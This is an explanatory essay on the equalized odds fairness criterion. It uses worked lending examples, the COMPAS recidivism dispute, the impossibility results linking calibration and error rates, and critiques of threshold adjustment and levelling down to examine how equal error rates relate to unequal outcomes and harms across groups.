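# Equalized odds and its long-term consequences: why equal error rates may not equalise outcomes once errors can be contested

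## How decision systems make errors, and how errors are compared across groups

Equalized odds is a fairness test for systems that decide things such as who gets a loan or is released on bail. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Roughly, a system passes if it makes mistakes at the same rates in every group, for instance among women and among men. The test covers only the system's initial decisions, which people can contest. If members of one group get mistakes overturned more easily, error rates that were equal at first will become unequal. How much that matters depends on how the system makes mistakes.

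Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 of whom would repay a loan. The lender has to decide without knowing which ones, and accepts 500 people, 400 of whom would repay. "Positive" describes an applicant who would repay or a decision to accept.

| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) |
| Refused | 100 (false negatives) | 400 (true negatives) |

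The rest of the subject depends on four rates that can be calculated from this table. The base rate is the share of the group that would repay, 500 of 1,000 (50%). Among people who would repay, the true positive rate is the share who get the loan, 400 of 500 (80%), and the false negative rate is the share who are refused, the other 20%. Among people who would not repay, the false positive rate is the share who get the loan, 100 of 500 (20%).

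The error rates run down the columns: they take everyone who would repay (or everyone who would not) and ask how the lender treated them. Reading along the top row answers a different question, namely how many of the accepted people repay. Statisticians call that share the positive predictive value. It is also 80% here, but only because the numbers are symmetrical, and the two will soon come apart. (A real lender sees only the top row, since nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.)

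### Scores and thresholds

Most systems first compute a score, an estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. The lender then accepts everyone who scores at or above a threshold. Suppose the score takes only four values, and 250 applicants get each.

| Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| 70% | 250 | 175 | 75 |
| 30% | 250 | 75 | 175 |
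| 10% | 250 | 25 | 225 |

A threshold of 70% gives the results above. If the lender raises it to 90%, the false positive rate falls from 20% to 5%, but the true positive rate falls from 80% to 45%, so more than half of the good payers are refused loans. If the lender lowers it to 30%, 95% of the good payers get loans, but so do 55% of the people who will default. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the lender needs better information about the applicants.

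The threshold depends mostly on how much the lender loses on a bad loan and earns on a good one. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, gives an example in which a bad loan costs the lender six times what a good loan earns. Lending is then profitable only when the chance of repayment is above six in seven, about 86%, so this lender would lend only to the 90% band. If a bad loan cost only as much as a good one earned, the break-even point would be 50% and the 70% band would get loans too. Neither calculation includes the harm to an applicant of being refused.

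### The same lender and two groups

Those 1,000 people are group A, and the threshold stays at 70%. Group B also has 1,000 applicants, but they are poorer on average and fewer would repay. The lender's score gives 100 of them a 90% chance of repaying, 100 a 70% chance, 400 a 30% chance and 400 a 10% chance. So 320 would repay, a base rate of 32%.

Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group. This lender fails it badly, accepting 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Some people defend demographic parity because they think all groups have an equal claim to what is being handed out. Hardt and colleagues object that it permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. *Classification* points out that the careless choices then turn out badly and leave the second group with a poor track record. Hardt and colleagues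 also object that demographic parity would rule out a perfect predictor. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would accept 500 people from A and 320 from B, and it is hard to call that discrimination by the lender.

Another way to compare the groups is to ask whether a score means the same thing in both. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, 70% of the people who score 70% repay, and likewise for every other score. The lender's score is calibrated by assumption. Real scores are often nearly calibrated even when nobody designs them to be. In the textbook's example, a standard model trained on US census data to predict income gave scores that were very nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

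So the lender has a score that means the same for everyone and applies one threshold to everyone. The error rates come out like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of accepted people who repay | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |

The lender refuses half of the good payers in group B and a fifth of those in group A, even though it treats people with the same score alike. The gap arises because group B's scores are lower overall, including those of its good payers. Of group B's 320 good payers, 160 are in the bottom two bands, where the lender cannot use the score to distinguish them from people in the same band who would default.

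The lender could raise group B's true positive rate to 80% by lowering the bar for that group, but group B's false positive rate would then rise to 39%, about double group A's. To reach 80%, the lender must accept 256 good payers in group B. The top two bands supply 160, so the other 96 have to come from the 30% band, where the lender must accept 320 people to find them. The lender would then be giving loans to people in B with a score of 30% while refusing people in A with the same score.

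### The COMPAS dispute

This arithmetic was behind a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10, and judges may consult the score when deciding bail.

In the COMPAS literature, "positive" means "flagged as high risk", so a false positive is a person the program flagged who would not have reoffended. This error harms the defendant, whereas in lending the false negative harms the applicant.

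The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 defendants and treats a score of 5 or more as higher risk. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%) as higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had given low scores to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

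In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias. It argued mainly that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that about the same share of people rated higher risk reoffended in both groups. ProPublica's own tables support this fairly well, with 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Other researchers defended the scores as calibrated. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reported in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* that among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

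Predictive parity concerns everyone above a cut-off taken together, while calibration concerns each score separately, though people often treat these two defences as one. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, note that a single threshold generally breaks predictive parity even when the score is perfectly calibrated, because the people above the threshold in one group may score further above it than those in the other. The lending example satisfies both only because the 90% and 70% bands are the same size within each group.

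ProPublica answered that COMPAS had put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk category when only 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did. These gaps don't by themselves prove that the score is skewed. The imaginary lender's score is calibrated by construction, yet the lender accepts 500 people from group A, where 500 would repay, and only 200 from group B, where 320 would. ProPublica's better point came from the statistician Andrew Gelman, who told its reporters that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and still biased from the defendant's.

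The data had problems too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a processing error that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, when a corrected figure was 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, as expected, because the first is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the second only among reoffenders. Corbett-Davies and colleagues raised the concern that, because COMPAS predicts arrest, both the base rates and the error rates are wrong by an unknown amount if the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct. No such correction can resolve this.

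### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with one short equation that the COMPAS result was no accident. In the lender's terms it goes as follows. Write p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. Good payers with loans make up TPR × p of the group, and bad payers with loans make up FPR × (1 − p). The ratio of bad to good among accepted people is, by definition, (1 − PPV) / PPV. Put these together and

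FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

Suppose two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR. Then the only thing left on the right-hand side that can differ is p / (1 − p), and if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ as well. (The exceptions are degenerate, such as a lender who makes no false positives at all.)

Applying the equation to ProPublica's counts gives an estimate of the effect's size. Suppose the flag had the same predictive value (63%) and false negative rate (28%) for white defendants as for Black defendants. Because the base rate was 39% for white defendants and 51% for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would be 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported would remain.

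That argument is about yes-or-no decisions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a version for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They showed that three conditions can hold together only if the two groups have the same base rate or the prediction is perfect. The first condition is calibration within groups. The other two are "balance" conditions, which require people who would repay to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who would not. In the lending example, people who would repay have an average score of 70% in group A and 53% in group B, so balance fails.

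The reason is short. If a score is calibrated, its average over a group equals the group's base rate p. That average is also a mixture of the average score a of the people who would repay and the average score b of those who would not:

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, and therefore p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − a).

If a and b are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless a = 1 and b = 0. In that case prediction is perfect and the right-hand side becomes zero over zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These results hold however the score is produced, so they apply to a loan officer scoring by hand as much as to a machine.

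Equalising error rates between groups can make a flag less reliable for one group than for another. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that Chouldechova had reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The predictions were then right 59% of the time for white defendants, as before, and 69% of the time for Black defendants, up from 63%.

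The philosopher Robert Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal error rates are the wrong goal. He imagines the organiser of a caving trip who must exclude anyone over six feet tall but can only measure people's strides. A man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. More men are tall, however, so the organiser mistakenly excludes a larger share of the men who would have fitted than of the women who would have. To equalise those shares, the organiser would have to exclude some women while admitting men who are just as likely to be too tall. Long concludes that the unequal rates do not show unfairness, and that fairness consists in applying a suitable threshold to a calibrated score.

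The caving case is persuasive partly because missing the trip does little harm. Long is right that the lender treated equal scores equally, but it still refused loans to 160 good payers in group B because the score was too coarse to identify them. Hardt and colleagues focus on this uncertainty in the predictions. They argue that equal error rates move its burden from the group to the decision-maker, who can reduce it by collecting better data.

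## What equalized odds requires and how a system is made to meet it

A system satisfies equalized odds if, once you know whether a person truly qualifies, learning the person's group tells you nothing more about the decision the system will make. Hardt and colleagues put this formally: the prediction and the group are independent, conditional on the true outcome. For yes-or-no decisions this comes to two equations. Write D = 1 for a decision to lend, Y = 1 for people who would repay and Y = 0 for people who would not. Then

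Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, group A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, group B).

The first equation makes the true positive rates equal across groups, and the second does the same for the false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the first. Borrowers who would repay must then have the same chance of a loan in both groups, but the chance for those who would default may differ by group.

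Hardt and colleagues preferred equalized odds to demographic parity mainly because a perfect predictor always satisfies it, whatever the base rates. The criterion also gets easier to meet as predictions improve, so a lender's aim of accuracy and a regulator's aim of equal error rates are roughly aligned. But a lender who refuses everybody also satisfies it, and so does one who grants loans by lottery. The criterion requires equal error rates but doesn't limit how high they can be, and most objections to it start there.

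### Adjusting a finished system

Hardt and colleagues designed their method for existing systems. The lender keeps its score and changes only the rule that turns a score into a decision. It needs past data on how scores, groups and outcomes are related to work out the new rule, but only each applicant's score and group to apply it.

Within one group, each possible threshold gives one true positive rate and one false positive rate. The ROC curve plots these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. It starts where both rates are 0%, because the lender refuses everyone, and ends where both are 100%, because it accepts everyone. The higher the curve, the better the score separates good payers from bad ones.

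For the lender with groups A and B, the curves run through these points:

| Accept scores of | Group A: false / true positive rate | Group B: false / true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% / 45% | 1.5% / 28% |
| 70% and up | 20% / 80% | 6% / 50% |
| 30% and up | 55% / 95% | 47% / 87.5% |

The lender can also reach points between these by tossing a coin for each applicant to choose which of two thresholds to apply. A fair coin puts its rates halfway along the straight line joining the two points, and a weighted coin can put them anywhere else on that line. By mixing thresholds, the lender can therefore reach every point from the curve down to the diagonal, where the decision is a pure lottery.

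Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in the overlap between the regions each group can reach. The upper edge of the overlap follows whichever curve is lower. Here that is group A's curve up to a false positive rate of about 8%, where the curves cross, and group B's curve after that.

The lender then picks the point in the overlap that costs it least. If a bad loan loses as much as a good loan earns, that point is where the two curves cross, with a true positive rate of 51.9% and a false positive rate of 7.9%. To reach it, the lender accepts everyone in group A's 90% band and a random fifth of its 70% band. In group B it accepts everyone in the top two bands and a random 5% of the 30% band.

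The answer changes a lot if a bad loan loses only half of what a good one earns. The table shows the profit in both cases as a multiple of what one good loan earns.

| A bad loan loses | Rule | Group A: true / false positive rate | Group B: true / false positive rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as much as a good one earns | one threshold | 80% / 20% | 50% / 6% | 420 |
| | equal opportunity | 50% / 7% | 50% / 6% | 334 |
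| | equalized odds | 52% / 8% | 52% / 8% | 332 |
| half as much | one threshold | 80% / 20% | 50% / 6% | 490 |
| | equal opportunity | 80% / 20% | 80% / 39% | 474 |
| | equalized odds | 87.5% / 47% | 87.5% / 47% | 440 |

In the first case, the cheapest way for the lender to equalise error rates is to turn away good payers in group A. The number of good payers in group A with loans falls from 400 to 259, while six more good payers in group B get loans. The second case uses the same score and criterion, but bad loans cost little enough that the lender expands lending, and good payers in both groups gain.

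The last row also shows an uncomfortable effect of randomisation. Its point lies below group A's curve, so the lender has to make worse decisions about group A than its score allows. Besides the two top bands, it must accept about 40% of A's 30% band and 29% of A's 10% band, chosen by lot. Some people with a 10% chance of repaying therefore get loans while others with a 30% chance do not. Equal opportunity never requires this because it doesn't constrain false positive rates. Each group can stay on its own curve, and with a fine-grained score one fixed threshold per group is enough.

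(A lender that has only yes-or-no decisions and no score can do something similar by reversing a random share of them. The reachable region is then much smaller.)

Hardt and colleagues also proved that if a score is close to the best estimate the available information allows, adjusting it afterwards produces a system close to the best of all those that satisfy equalized odds. Other researchers then published hundreds of papers on methods meant to do better. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argued that many of the comparisons had been unfair, because the rival methods started from more accurate models or had to equalize error rates only approximately, while the adjustment had to equalize them exactly.

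Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, most of them on US census data, for tasks such as predicting income or employment. For every model, including the ones built to be fair, they first chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy with no fairness requirement. They then adjusted the most accurate model to each level of inequality in turn, and it matched or beat every other model. The result covers only data in tables, not images or text. Cruz and Hardt also say that it has no bearing on whether anyone should equalise error rates.

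### The credit score case study

Hardt and colleagues tested the criterion on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for people recorded as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, which implies that a bad loan loses about 4.6 times what a good one earns. That rate corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. They then worked out the most profitable policy under each of five rules.

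| Rule | Requirement | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | none; each group gets its own most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race blind | one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | the same share of non-defaulters qualify in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | the same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify in each group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | the same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

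Under the first two rules, Black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than white or Asian people who would not have defaulted. Demographic parity reversed this. Equal opportunity closed the gap at less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity.

Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the score predicted default best for white people. Equal opportunity let the lender keep using that extra accuracy, but equalized odds required it to treat everyone as though they were as hard to predict as the hardest group. Equalized odds also made lending more cautious, so non-defaulters in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan. This levelling down, which critics later made their main objection, already appears in the original paper.

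I would not rely on the exact percentages, because Hardt and colleagues used default on any account, which is far more common than default on a particular new loan (18% against about 2% at the cut-off). They chose the more common event because it makes the difference between the two criteria easier to see.

 

### Who pays for poor prediction

When a lender that only maximises profit predicts badly for some group, much of the harm falls on the group's good payers, and if the group is small, improving the predictions may never be profitable. Hardt and colleagues want to move this burden to the decision maker. Equalized odds puts especially strong pressure on the lender to collect better data, because the cost of predicting badly for a small group does not shrink with the group's size.

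The lending example partly supports this. Suppose a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, and new data could raise group B's curve to match group A's wherever it is now lower. A lender free to maximise profit would gain nothing from the data. With it, the lender's best policy in group B would be to make 256 good loans and 136 bad ones, for a profit of 120. It already earns 120 there from 160 good loans and 40 bad ones. Under equalized odds, the data would raise the lender's total profit from 332 to 420, so only the constrained lender has a reason to pay for it.

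The incentive to get better data ends, however, once group B is as predictable as group A. If the new data made group B perfectly predictable, the unconstrained lender would gain 200 units of profit and the constrained lender still only 88, since group B's error rates would have to match group A's. While the constrained lender waits for better data, it gives up 88 units of profit in the same case, and 141 good payers in group A go without loans.

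### What the test cannot see

Anyone who has each person's prediction, outcome and group can check equalized odds, even if the system is a trade secret. The drawback is that these data can't always distinguish fair systems from unfair ones. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that call for different moral judgements but produce identical data.

In both situations, half the people belong to each group, and about 88% of one group repay against 12% of the other. In the first, the lender sees a marker of group membership, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, and a record of financial activity. The record is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score combines the two, so it gives applicants from the group that repays less often lower scores than others with the same financial record. A score that uses financial activity alone satisfies equalized odds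 and seems the obviously fair choice.

In the second situation, repayment depends on wealth. The groups differ in wealth, but equally wealthy people are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. Wealth is the most accurate score, and few people would call it discriminatory in itself, but it fails equalized odds. To meet the criterion, the lender has to hold the richer group to a higher standard.

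Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that outcomes, groups, accurate scores and corrected scores have the same joint distribution in both cases. Any test that uses only these quantities therefore gives the same result for the profiling score and the wealth score. Access to the underlying features doesn't distinguish the two cases either, unless one makes assumptions about causation. They concluded that a violation is a reason to investigate and that passing is not conclusive. They also advised lenders to adjust a system only when they can no longer get better features or more data.

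### Objections to equalising the first decision

Randomisation is the easiest part of the method to criticise. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, applied the two-threshold method to the same 2003 credit data, with scores from 0 to 100. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 and another with a score of 25 each had a 50% chance of a loan, although the second was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant could get at any score where a lottery decided the outcome.

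Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, add that people expect a decision to rest on reasons, and that a coin toss makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for the result. They reject the defence that the lottery applies only to people in the middle of the score range, where the score is uncertain anyway, arguing that a score can be wrong about who is a borderline case and that the method doesn't limit how wide the middle can be. In the last row of the lending table, the middle range includes half of group A.

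Small and colleagues replace the flat probability with one that rises smoothly with the score. On the credit data and COMPAS, this kept the group error rates equal without losing accuracy. It removes the sudden jumps in probability, though chance still decides cases with intermediate scores.

Even without the lottery, using different thresholds can give worse decisions to some people in every group. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with diabetes screening, using survey and laboratory data on 18,000 American adults. On the estimate it uses, screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. With this threshold, the system misses 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. To bring both rates to 0.7%, a clinic would have to screen white patients whose risk is above 0.9% but Asian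 patients only if their risk is above 2.5%. Some white patients would then undergo screening that does them more harm than good, and some Asian patients would miss screening that they need.

This is a strong argument against equalising error rates in the clinic. More of the white patients' cases fall below the threshold because white patients' risk is lower overall, and equalising would take tests away from the group at higher risk. The argument depends on 1.5% being the right threshold for everyone, which it would not be if a missed diagnosis did more damage in one group than in another. In that situation, the clinic should set its thresholds according to the damage, and those thresholds would produce equal error rates only by chance.

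Weerts and colleagues find circumstances in which equalized odds is a defensible aim. In one, unjust conditions have lowered a group's base rate, and its members can reasonably object to a system that reproduces the effect. In another, the groups have the same base rate but the model predicts less well for one of them. Adjusting thresholds is least useful in the second case, because it moves a group along its ROC curve but cannot raise the curve. It can therefore equalise error rates only by making predictions worse for the better-predicted group.

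Philosophers had long made the same complaint about equality in general. Their levelling-down objection is that equality can come from making some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply it to fairness methods in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, using the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients. The hospital can lower the risk threshold for Black patients and catch more cancers, but this causes more unnecessary scans. At some point further false alarms become unacceptable, and a gap remains. The hospital can still close it by switching some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but then more cancers are missed and no Black patient benefits.

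They explain why standard methods tend to do this. The software looks for the most accurate system among those with equal rates. Accuracy falls least when it changes decisions on the cases the system is least sure about, and both groups have such cases, so it raises one group's rate and lowers the other's until they match. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from the guide to Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, with slightly larger models, and saw this pattern for all three fairness measures they tried.

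Whether one group's loss helps the other depends on what the system hands out. Weerts and colleagues point out that when an employer has a fixed number of interviews, a place that one group loses goes to someone else. But missing one patient's tumour does not free up anything for another patient.

One reply is that the problem comes from what the software maximises. Many pairs of error rates satisfy equalized odds, and in the lending example, meeting the criterion raised or lowered the number of good payers with loans depending on the cost of a bad loan. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that requiring equal rates leaves many possible systems, and propose setting a minimum instead, such as a true positive rate that the system must reach in every group. A hospital would then have no reason to lower the rate for a group already above the minimum. They would keep equal opportunity as a warning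 sign, which is close to how Hardt and colleagues described their own test.

The other reply is that the loss is meant to give the decision maker an incentive to buy better data. This is tolerable in lending, where the lender loses money, but it is a poor argument in cancer screening, where patients whose tumours go unflagged would suffer the harm meant to motivate the hospital.

### Use and measurement in 2025 and 2026

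According to *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025), it is standard practice to adjust systems to meet requirements such as equal opportunity. Developers can do it with a few lines of code, but the results vary. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) ran Fairlearn's threshold adjustment on data from areas including lending, criminal justice and education. When the adjustment was set to equalized odds, the largest gap in error rates between groups narrowed in 15 of 21 combinations of model and dataset and widened in the other six. In data on law students, the gap fell from 0.53 to 0.01 for one model. In data on agricultural loans, where the gap was already small, it rose from 0.07 to 0.18 for the same type of model.

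Some of this is a measurement problem. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and one model's gap before adjustment was 1.0, the largest possible. Without the very small groups, it was 0.3. Accuracy figures can also mislead. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), threshold adjustment lowered the worst-off subgroup's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average, but lowered its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people who qualify and people who do not, by only 3.2 points. Most of the apparent harm came from moving the threshold. Adjustment also performed well in *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which compared fairness methods for models trained on artificial data generated to protect people's privacy.

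Equal opportunity places no limit on false positives. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports a test of a student early-warning system in which "positive" means that the system rates a student as on track. A false positive is therefore a struggling student who never appears on an adviser's dashboard. Enforcing equal opportunity between genders raised the true positive rate above 99% for every gender group, but the false positive rate rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men.

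Outside such tests, it is often impossible to tell whether a system meets equalized odds, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) partly solved this problem by searching American mortgage records for pairs of almost identical applications. They estimate that over 92% of the matches were one person applying to more than one lender. If one lender refused, another accepted, and the borrower kept up the payments, the refusal was probably a mistake.

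Among borrowers who did not default on loans made from 2018 to 2021, Black applicants were six percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had every application approved. Among those who defaulted there was little difference, with about 15% of each group having had every application approved. The method leaves out people whom every lender refused, and mistakes may hurt them most.

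Gradwohl and colleagues' main result concerns good payers whom every lender refuses. Suppose two lenders each refuse 20% of good payers in both groups, so each satisfies equal opportunity. For the first group, the lenders use separate data and make unrelated mistakes, so only 4% of good payers are refused by both. For the second group, they buy the same outside system and refuse the same people, so 20% of good payers get no loan. When Gradwohl and colleagues simulated competing lenders on real loan data, adjusting each lender to satisfy equal opportunity often widened the gap between groups in the share of good payers refused by every lender.

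## Why the same error can cost one group more than another

Equalized odds requires equal error rates across groups, but the groups can still differ in how many members get loans, how many good payers the lender turns away, and how much a person loses by being turned away.

For example, a new lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two new groups, C and D. In both groups, it accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default.

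| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 480 | 320 |
| Would default and get a loan | 40 | 60 |
| Share accepted | 52% | 38% |
| Would repay and are refused | 120 | 80 |

### The share accepted

The people a lender accepts are some of the group's good payers and some of its defaulters. With p, TPR and FPR as before,

share accepted = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

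Under equalized odds only p can differ between groups. Group C's share is 10% + 70% × 60% = 52%, and group D's is 10% + 70% × 40% = 38%. Subtracting one from the other gives

gap in shares accepted = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates,

so a gap of 20 points in base rates becomes a gap of 14 points in loans.

McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proved this relation for yes-or-no decisions and two groups. If the base rates differ, the lender makes some mistakes, and good payers are more likely to get loans than defaulters are, then TPR − FPR lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the gap in loans is smaller than the gap in base rates but never disappears. Almost any real lender meets these assumptions.

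With a single threshold, the lender accepted 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 30 points, although the base rates differed by only 18 points. Under equalized odds it accepts 30% and 22%, or 67% and 60% if bad loans cost half as much. This is good evidence in favour of equalized odds, because a single threshold can magnify a difference between groups and equalized odds rules that out.

McNamara also trained a standard model on ProPublica's Florida data, and its predictions closely matched the groups' recorded reoffending rates. It predicted 55.2% for Black defendants and 40.7% for everyone else, against recorded rates of 54.1% and 39.9%. An imperfect model that reproduces the whole gap between groups must violate equalized odds, and this one did. Among people who did not reoffend, its average predicted risk was 47.8% for Black defendants and 36.2% for the others. When McNamara altered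 the data to make race harder to infer, the two groups' predictions and error rates moved closer together, but the model became less accurate.

TPR − FPR also measures accuracy, so the lender's mistakes narrow the gap in loans. Lending by lottery would close the gap completely, and a perfect predictor would restore all 20 points. Better data, which Hardt and colleagues hoped lenders would buy, would therefore widen the gap again.

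The result also weakens quickly when error rates are only roughly equal. If each group's rates can be up to 5% above or below the common ones (a true positive rate between 76% and 84%, for instance), McNamara's bounds put the gap in loans between C and D anywhere from 9.5 to 18.5 points. If they can differ by up to 7%, the bounds no longer rule out a gap of 20 points.

Not every loan benefits the borrower, either. In group D, 60 of the 380 borrowers (16%) will default, compared with 40 of 520 (8%) in group C.

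### The number of people wronged

Group C has more good payers than group D, so equal false negative rates lead to more wrongful refusals in group C (120, compared with 80 in group D). This is the opposite of the usual account, in which equal error rates hide a heavier burden on the poorer group. The same thing happens in bail decisions. If COMPAS wrongly flagged 20% of the people in each group who would not be rearrested, it would wrongly flag about 98 of every 1,000 Black defendants in ProPublica's data and 122 of every 1,000 white defendants, because a larger share of the white defendants were not rearrested.

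Someone who thinks that equal error rates leave group D worse off therefore can't rely on the number of refusals. The argument needs a further premise, that each refusal does more damage in D. For wrongful refusals,

expected loss per member = base rate × false negative rate × cost of an error.

(Loans to people who default add a second term, equal to one minus the base rate, times the false positive rate, times what default costs the borrower.) If a wrongful refusal costs $1,000 in both groups, the average loss from wrongful refusals is $120 per member in group C and $80 in group D. If it costs $2,000 in D, the average loss there rises to $160. The average losses are equal when a wrongful refusal costs one and a half times as much in D as in C.

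The answer changes if the average covers only good payers. The base rate then no longer matters, and D is worse off if an error costs even slightly more there than in C. So if an error costs between 1 and 1.5 times as much in D, D's good payers lose more on average than C's, but D's members as a whole lose less than C's. The average over good payers is the right one for an applicant who wants to know what risk the lender exposed her to. For questions about a neighbourhood or community, where families and local businesses share the loss, the average over everybody is more suitable.

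In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) base their account of discrimination on a definition from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Under this definition, wrongful discrimination normally involves treating people worse because of their group in a way that leaves the group worse off relative to others. Loi and Heitz describe one case in which scores that mean different things in two groups harm one of them, and another in which the same flaw harms nobody. They conclude that an example in which fairness requires calibration or equal error rates does not show that fairness requires the same in other cases.

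### What makes a refusal costly

Mittelstadt and colleagues match fairness measures to the errors that do harm. Equal opportunity suits decisions such as cancer diagnosis, where nearly all the harm comes from missed cases, and equalized odds suits decisions where both kinds of error matter. A lender can use this to decide which errors to count, but two people who suffer the same kind of error can lose very different amounts.

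The most obvious reason is that some groups have less savings than others. Ramnarayan's *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) compares a group with a median income of $25,000 a year to one with a median of $120,000. Someone on the lower income might use a loan to buy a car, which could let them reach better jobs or move somewhere cheaper. The richer applicant may also have a good use for the money, but the gain would have to be very large to matter as much.

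The cost of a wrongful refusal also depends on whether anyone else will lend. Suppose a loan is worth $5,000 to an applicant, and applying again costs $200 in time and fees. If the next lender refuses 20% of good payers and its mistakes are unrelated to the first lender's, the expected cost of the first refusal is $200 + 20% × $5,000, or $1,200. If the next lender uses the same scoring system and refuses the same people, the cost is $5,200, even if the first lender's false negative rate is 20% in both cases.

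*Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, points out that race and gender can limit a person's access to jobs, education, credit and housing all at once, so an applicant whom one lender refuses may have few other ways to raise money. A mistaken refusal also does more harm when the applicant has dependants, because they share the loss. The effort of getting the mistake overturned adds to the harm, which may grow further if one refusal makes the next more likely.

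These reasons to expect the harm to differ are weaker evidence than a measurement would be. Ramnarayan relies on the general finding that an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, and does not estimate what refused borrowers lost. He also assumes loans of a fixed size. If richer people apply for larger loans, the difference would be smaller.

### Equalising the loss instead of the rate

Ramnarayan's proposal, equalized financial impact, replaces the false negative rate with a weighted version. The lender sorts good payers into income brackets and weights each bracket by the value of a loan to someone on that income. Within each group, the lender takes the share of good payers who are in a bracket and get refused, multiplies it by the bracket's weight, and adds up the results for all brackets. The total has to be the same in every group. If all the weights are equal, this requirement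 is the same as equal opportunity.

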